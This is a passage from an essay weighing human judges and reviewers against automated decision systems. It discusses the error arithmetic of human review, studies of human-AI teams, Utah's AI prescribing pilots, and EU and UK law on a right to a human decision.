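Other people may have claims that the defendant can't waive. Susienka notes that judges also owe justice and respect to victims. A victim might want a person to hear what the burglar did to her. If role-reversibility matters because citizens should govern themselves, the defendant can't waive it alone either. A court could meet the victim's claim by having an official hear her, but this would not satisfy someone who thinks citizens must do the judging themselves.

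The choice could also be evidence of the defendant's guilt or innocence. Suppose that 1,800 of the 2,000 innocent defendants choose the machine because it is more accurate, while half of the 8,000 guilty ones choose a judge in the hope of mercy. The judges then try 200 innocent people and 4,000 guilty ones, so about 95 per cent of the people they see are guilty, compared with 80 per cent of all defendants. A judge who knows this may trust defendants less. An innocent woman who chose a judge because she wanted a human to hear her would then face a greater risk of conviction. The court could reduce this effect by also sending judges a random selection of the defendants who had no preference.

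Delay can make the choice between a machine and a judge less free. If a machine trial is available tomorrow and a judge only in six months, a defendant waiting in jail may choose the machine just to get out. Her choice doesn't show that she cares little about having a human judge, since she might have waited 11 days for one. A court that wants her waiver to count should make the waiting times similar, or at least not keep her in jail while she waits.

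Some people can't choose between human and machine judgment. Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient who should diagnose him, and an army doesn't ask villagers whether a pilot or a machine should attack the truck outside their homes. Whoever decides for them can still ask what each would have reason to choose. The villagers would presumably want whichever attacker is less likely to hit them, or no attack.

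## Human review and the legal right to a human decision

Many institutions use both a human and a machine to avoid choosing between them. In *human review*, the machine proposes a decision, and a person checks it and can change it. This is meant to combine the machine's accuracy with a human's attention to the person concerned, but whether it provides either depends on what the reviewer does.

### When review reduces errors

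Review makes decisions more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Let *e* be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of its mistakes that she catches, and *o* the share of its correct outputs that she overturns. In a yes-or-no decision, review reduces errors when:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *o*

If a machine errs in 3 per cent of cases, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of its mistakes removes 1.2 percentage points of error. But if she also overturns 2 per cent of its correct outputs, she adds 1.94 points, because there are so many more correct outputs than wrong ones. The error rate therefore rises from 3 to 3.74 per cent. To keep it at 3 per cent, she would have to be about 32 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one.

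The same reviewer has different effects on different machines:

| Machine's error rate | Errors she catches | Errors she adds | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40% | 1.98% | 2.58% |
| 3% | 1.20% | 1.94% | 3.74% |
| 5% | 2.00% | 1.90% | 4.90% |
| 20% | 8.00% | 1.60% | 13.60% |

The reviewer improves accuracy only if the machine errs in more than about 4.8 per cent of cases. If an office hired her to check a poor system and later replaced it with a better one, she could therefore make the results worse while working just as she did before. If she approved everything, the machine with a 3 per cent error rate would still have that rate after her review. Her salary would be wasted, but accuracy would suffer only if the office dropped other checks because it believed she was catching mistakes.

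Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's MiDAS software tagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and about 85 per cent of the tags were wrong, according to Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. Even cancelling every tag would have reduced the mistakes from about 85 in every 100 tagged claims to about 15. When people worked with the software, about 44 per cent of the accusations were false. That was a large improvement if the two groups of claims were similar, but the error rate was still far too high.

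Some institutions review a case only if someone appeals. In a hypothetical welfare office, a machine refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. Twenty of the people wrongly refused appeal, as do 100 of those rightly refused. A reviewer who accepts 80 per cent of the justified appeals and 20 per cent of the unjustified ones corrects 16 mistakes and makes 20 new ones. Huq warns that review on appeal can add more mistakes than it corrects in this way, and adds that wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case.

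However, counting mistakes equally undervalues the appeals if refusing an eligible family does more harm than paying an ineligible one. If it does twice as much harm, the reviewer prevents 32 units of harm and causes 20. Huq rightly replies that paying the wrong person also does harm, since the money could have gone to someone in need. The office has to compare the two harms before it can tell whether its appeals are worthwhile.

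### Evidence on people who overrule machines

Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Huq cites two studies with similar results, in which probation officers who adjusted the risk scores of the people they supervised made the predictions less accurate overall.

Huq's other example is the federal sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm. In 2005 the US Supreme Court allowed judges to depart from them. Differences between judges then increased sharply, almost doubling in some courts, so a defendant's sentence depended more on which judge she got. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. These findings are weaker evidence of error than the probation studies, because nobody knows the right sentences and the guidelines may have been too harsh.

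People can also defer too much to machines. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a computer's answer instead of looking for further information. Huq wrote in 2020 that there was no strong evidence of it for machine learning. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) cites studies of people relying too much on AI and of people relying too little on it.

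Their own analysis pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95 per cent of the human-AI teams, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in human review. The teams did better than people working alone, but on average worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an effect size of −0.23. They were less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people (−0.54), but outdid both when the people were better (0.46).

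Experiments that used the same design for several tasks show that human review can make an AI's answers either less or more accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answers 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people who saw its answers 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine. If so, human reviewers help most on tasks that people already do well, and an institution has little reason to use a machine for those.

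The pattern has continued with newer systems. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for and analyse experiments on generative AI, and the agents collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI teams outperformed people working alone by an effect size of 0.53, but trailed the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, and the AI agents may have misread some papers. Teams did better when humans and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a bail court should ask a person to find out what is missing from the file rather than to redo the machine's prediction.

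Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes a trade-off in which a human in the loop increases the uptake of automated decisions but lowers their accuracy. The loss of accuracy may be justified if people would otherwise reject the machine and rely on much worse human decisions.

Requiring a human decision doesn't guarantee that anyone will question a computer. In British courts, humans prosecuted many local postmasters for fraud and convicted them because of errors in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. As CCR Voices recounts, people thought Horizon couldn't make errors, while the Post Office and the manufacturer, Fujitsu, concealed its faults. The postmasters needed access to the evidence that the computer was wrong.

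### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne. The pilot involves "three stages of physician review" (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The stakes are low. The system treats only adults, excludes severe acne and chooses from preapproved treatments applied to the skin (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

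For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, covering up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. In the last stage, doctors check only a sample. Accounts differ on the details. According to the company, as reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two doctors approve each early prescription, and in the last stage doctors review a monthly sample of 10 per cent plus every case with a side effect. ASCO AI in Oncology mentions one doctor at the start and weekly samples at the end.

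Only the first stage gives patients a human decision. In the second, a doctor may find a mistake only after the patient has started using the cream, and in the third, most patients never have a doctor look at their case unless they ask to message one. Sampling can still protect patients as a group. If ten of the AI's 1,000 monthly prescriptions were unsuitable, a 10 per cent sample would have about a 35 per cent chance of missing all ten in a given month, and about a 4 per cent chance of doing so three months in a row.

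Moving to the next stage requires 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Agreement may overstate accuracy, because doctors who see the AI's proposal first may accept it too readily. The figure would be better evidence if they chose a treatment before seeing the proposal. The absence of serious adverse events is also limited evidence of safety, because even if none of 500 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170.

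In an earlier Utah pilot involving more serious medicine, Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for 191 drugs, including psychiatric ones. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the company's doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the software recommended. They asked for more information about the other 9 per cent, but a second doctor usually thought this unnecessary, and in 97 per cent of all cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. About two-thirds of the first doctors' doubts may therefore have been false alarms, unless the second doctors were too lenient.

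The Utah Medical Board (2026), the state's medical licensing board, wanted the Doctronic pilot suspended. It said in an April letter that each refill requires a new assessment to adjust doses and watch for side effects or drug interactions. These reasons concern outcomes, and better evidence about the software could address them. A patient who thinks her doctor owes her personal attention would still have a complaint even if the software never missed an interaction.

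### Reviewers who nearly always agree

How often a reviewer agrees with a machine doesn't show whether she considers anyone's case. If the machine is right 97 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 97 per cent of the time, and so will someone who overturns three decisions in every 100 at random. Her office would learn more by adding files with known errors to her pile and checking whether she notices them.

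To fulfil a duty of consideration, a reviewer needs the applicant's evidence as well as the machine's answer, and enough time to read that evidence. A reviewer with 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If the reviewer only glances at the score, the applicant gets no consideration beyond the machine's assessment.

A reviewer who is free to disagree can also give the person affected recognition, in Susienka's sense, but only before the decision takes effect. A doctor who checks an AI's prescriptions from last month may catch a dangerous pattern, but no one bore the weight of those decisions when the AI made them.

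Human review is usually designed for accuracy alone. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* objects that such review preserves nothing uniquely human, since computers are probably better at that sort of reasoning. Such review also makes the result depend on which reviewer someone gets. The objection applies to most offices, but not to a judge who hears the defendant and decides for herself whether the proposed sentence is right.

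A reviewer's signature gives the public someone to blame, but it may not close the responsibility gap, because the reviewer can become a *moral crumple zone*. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term, which comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the person closest to the failure takes the blame, which protects the company that built the system and the managers who chose it.

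Suppose our reviewer approves a wrongful refusal in her two and a half minutes, a family loses its home, and the office fires her. She may have been careless, but she didn't set her workload or choose software that hid the decisive document. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that such arrangements can fail in ways the human often can't control, and recommends that the law assign responsibility accordingly and avoid making anyone a scapegoat.

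A human reviewer can fairly answer for a decision only if she had the information, time and authority to change it. If her managers withheld any of these, they must answer for that. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Utah's contract with Nolla Health, makes the company fully responsible for monitoring its system and forbids it to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm, so the company cannot pass all the blame to its doctors or patients.

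### What the law requires

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) warns lawmakers about the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They fall into it when they add a human to make up for a machine's weaknesses and expect the best of both. The hotel-review experiment shows how this can fail. Nevertheless, governments from the European Union to China have endorsed some right to a human decision.

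*The right to human decision* distinguishes three forms the right could take, which are a right to contest a machine's decision before a human, a right to opt out of machine decisions, and a right to have machines excluded from certain decisions altogether. A right to contest is mainly useful for correcting mistakes, although it also helps people get their evidence considered. A right to opt out makes sense if the duty to provide human judgment is owed to the individual, since she can then waive it. Exclusion suits those who think she can't waive it, for example because citizens must judge one another.

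Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation combines the first two forms. It gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision.

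The consent exception fits a duty-based right that its holder can waive, but the contract exception fits poorly because a lender's need for automation could remove a borrower's right without her agreement. Under official guidance reprinted in Adams-Prassl (2025), *Should we ban automated decisions?*, a "token gesture" doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Both duty-based and outcome-based reasons support these conditions, since a reviewer who ignores the evidence neither catches mistakes nor gives the person any consideration.

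In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide who makes the decision when a lender uses a German credit agency's score. The agency could say that it only calculated the score, and the lender that its staff made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This stops companies from avoiding Article 22 by having an employee pass on the result, and it fits the idea that someone must really consider the borrower. Adams-Prassl thinks the ruling has added to the confusion about what the article covers. A loan officer who follows the score in 95 of 100 cases might be deferring to it, or might have checked each file and agreed with the score.

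Other rules fit one ground more clearly. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the same court required a human to re-examine any suspicious result from automated analysis of communications data before the authorities act against someone. Its reason was that such analysis involves some margin of error. That reason is outcome-based, because it would no longer apply if the analysis became perfect. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to take any decision to suspend or dismiss a platform worker, such as a delivery rider. It contains no exception for accurate software, so it comes closest to a duty-based rule, although a legislator who distrusts the software could also support it.

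Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, welfare and courts, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. The article is mostly outcome-based, since it aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It doesn't entitle anyone to a human decision. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues that neither law does enough about the quality of oversight.

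Article 14 doesn't yet apply to these companies. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

Britain has moved towards a right to contest automated decisions. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, an Oxford law professor, says in the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss* that people in Britain would have no general right to a human decision from January 2026. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards suit someone who wants mistakes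 corrected, but give less to someone who thinks a human should have been responsible for the decision from the start, because a human becomes involved only after the machine has decided, and only if the person affected asks.

### Huq's case against a general right

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq examines four possible justifications for such a right and finds that none supports a general one. Some authors still cite Huq as an advocate of the right, perhaps because the title sounds like a defence of it.

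The first argument for the right is accuracy. Machines often make fewer mistakes than people do, and human review can add mistakes, so accuracy doesn't support the right. The second argument is that individuals have an interest in taking part and giving reasons. A person may know a decisive fact, as Catherine Taylor did when she knew the drug charge was false. Huq answers that correcting her case leaves the flawed system in place for everyone else, and that officials should improve the data and test the software. Those changes would help later applicants, but they wouldn't get Taylor housing.

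The third justification concerns the quality of the state's actions. Officials should act for reasons and treat people as individuals, and a machine may seem to do neither. Huq responds that designers build reasons into software, and that officials often give none themselves. For example, the Supreme Court usually gives no explanation when it refuses to hear an appeal. But officials' frequent failure to give reasons doesn't show that they have no duty to give them. Huq argues more convincingly that machines can use individual evidence, while humans often rely on generalisations.

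The fourth justification is the effect of machine decisions on society, including the power they give to governments and large companies. Huq shares this worry but doubts that scattered individuals could correct the imbalance by using a right to a human decision. Breaking up concentrated power would be a more direct remedy.

Even if each reply succeeds, Huq has refuted only a general right to a human decision. A narrower right could apply to sentencing, where blame makes the duty-based arguments strongest. Huq also admits there is no complete answer in the paper to the claim that a state is legitimate only if people take part personally in its legal processes. Huq doesn't want machines to decide everything, because the technology of 2020 seemed unsuited to questions about causes or values. Language models have since weakened that practical limit, so the dispute now depends more on the moral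 arguments.

Psyche's article recommends enforcing Huq's alternative, a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, through compulsory audits or an ombudsman instead of individual lawsuits. The law professor Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's conclusion in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He argues that people should be able to demand the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it, and that they may one day demand that a machine decide. He notes that eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and that customers who use this service are more likely to return to eBay than those who never have a dispute.

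A dispute over a parcel involves little blame and doesn't threaten anyone's liberty, so we can learn little about defendants from eBay's customers. "Better" also needs a definition. If it means only more accurate, the proposal rests on the assumption that duty-based reasons count for nothing. If it includes respect and consideration, as Huq's mention of due process and equality suggests it might, people who want a human judge can accept the proposal and still argue that a human decision is sometimes better.

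### Defences of the right and its replacements

Tasioulas's reasons for human judges support a narrower right than the one Huq rejects, because they apply to decisions about what someone deserves, not to every automated refusal. The narrower right avoids many of Huq's objections. But a legal right must rest on something like an obligation, and Tasioulas leaves open whether these reasons amount to one.

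The international lawyer Yuval Shany, quoted in CCR Voices, argues that a right to a human decision could join existing human rights because its justifications are similar to those of the rights that protect due process, political participation, equality and dignity. This similarity makes the right intelligible but doesn't show that people need it. A defendant already has a right to a fair trial, so if a machine could give her one, a further right to a human decision would need a separate justification. Equality may be a reason to prefer the machine if human judges treat like cases differently.

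Adams-Prassl argues in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) that the legal right "has failed on all counts", including making decisions accurate and protecting individual dignity. The evidence on human-AI teams supports the claim about accuracy wherever machines outperform people. The claim about dignity is plausible when a reviewer approves whatever she receives. But an attentive judge with time and authority could still give a defendant recognition, so the failure of existing laws doesn't show that nobody is owed a human decision.

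Adams-Prassl proposes involving people at other points instead. Humans "before the loop" would help shape a system before anyone uses it, as when an employer consults staff about software that will manage them. Humans "after the loop" would hear challenges to individual decisions, and humans "above the loop" would regularly review the system's overall effects. Consultation and audits may well prevent more mistakes than having a person review every decision. But they offer little to a worker who wants someone to look at her case before she loses her job, and Adams-Prassl accepts that the law could ban fully automated dismissals.
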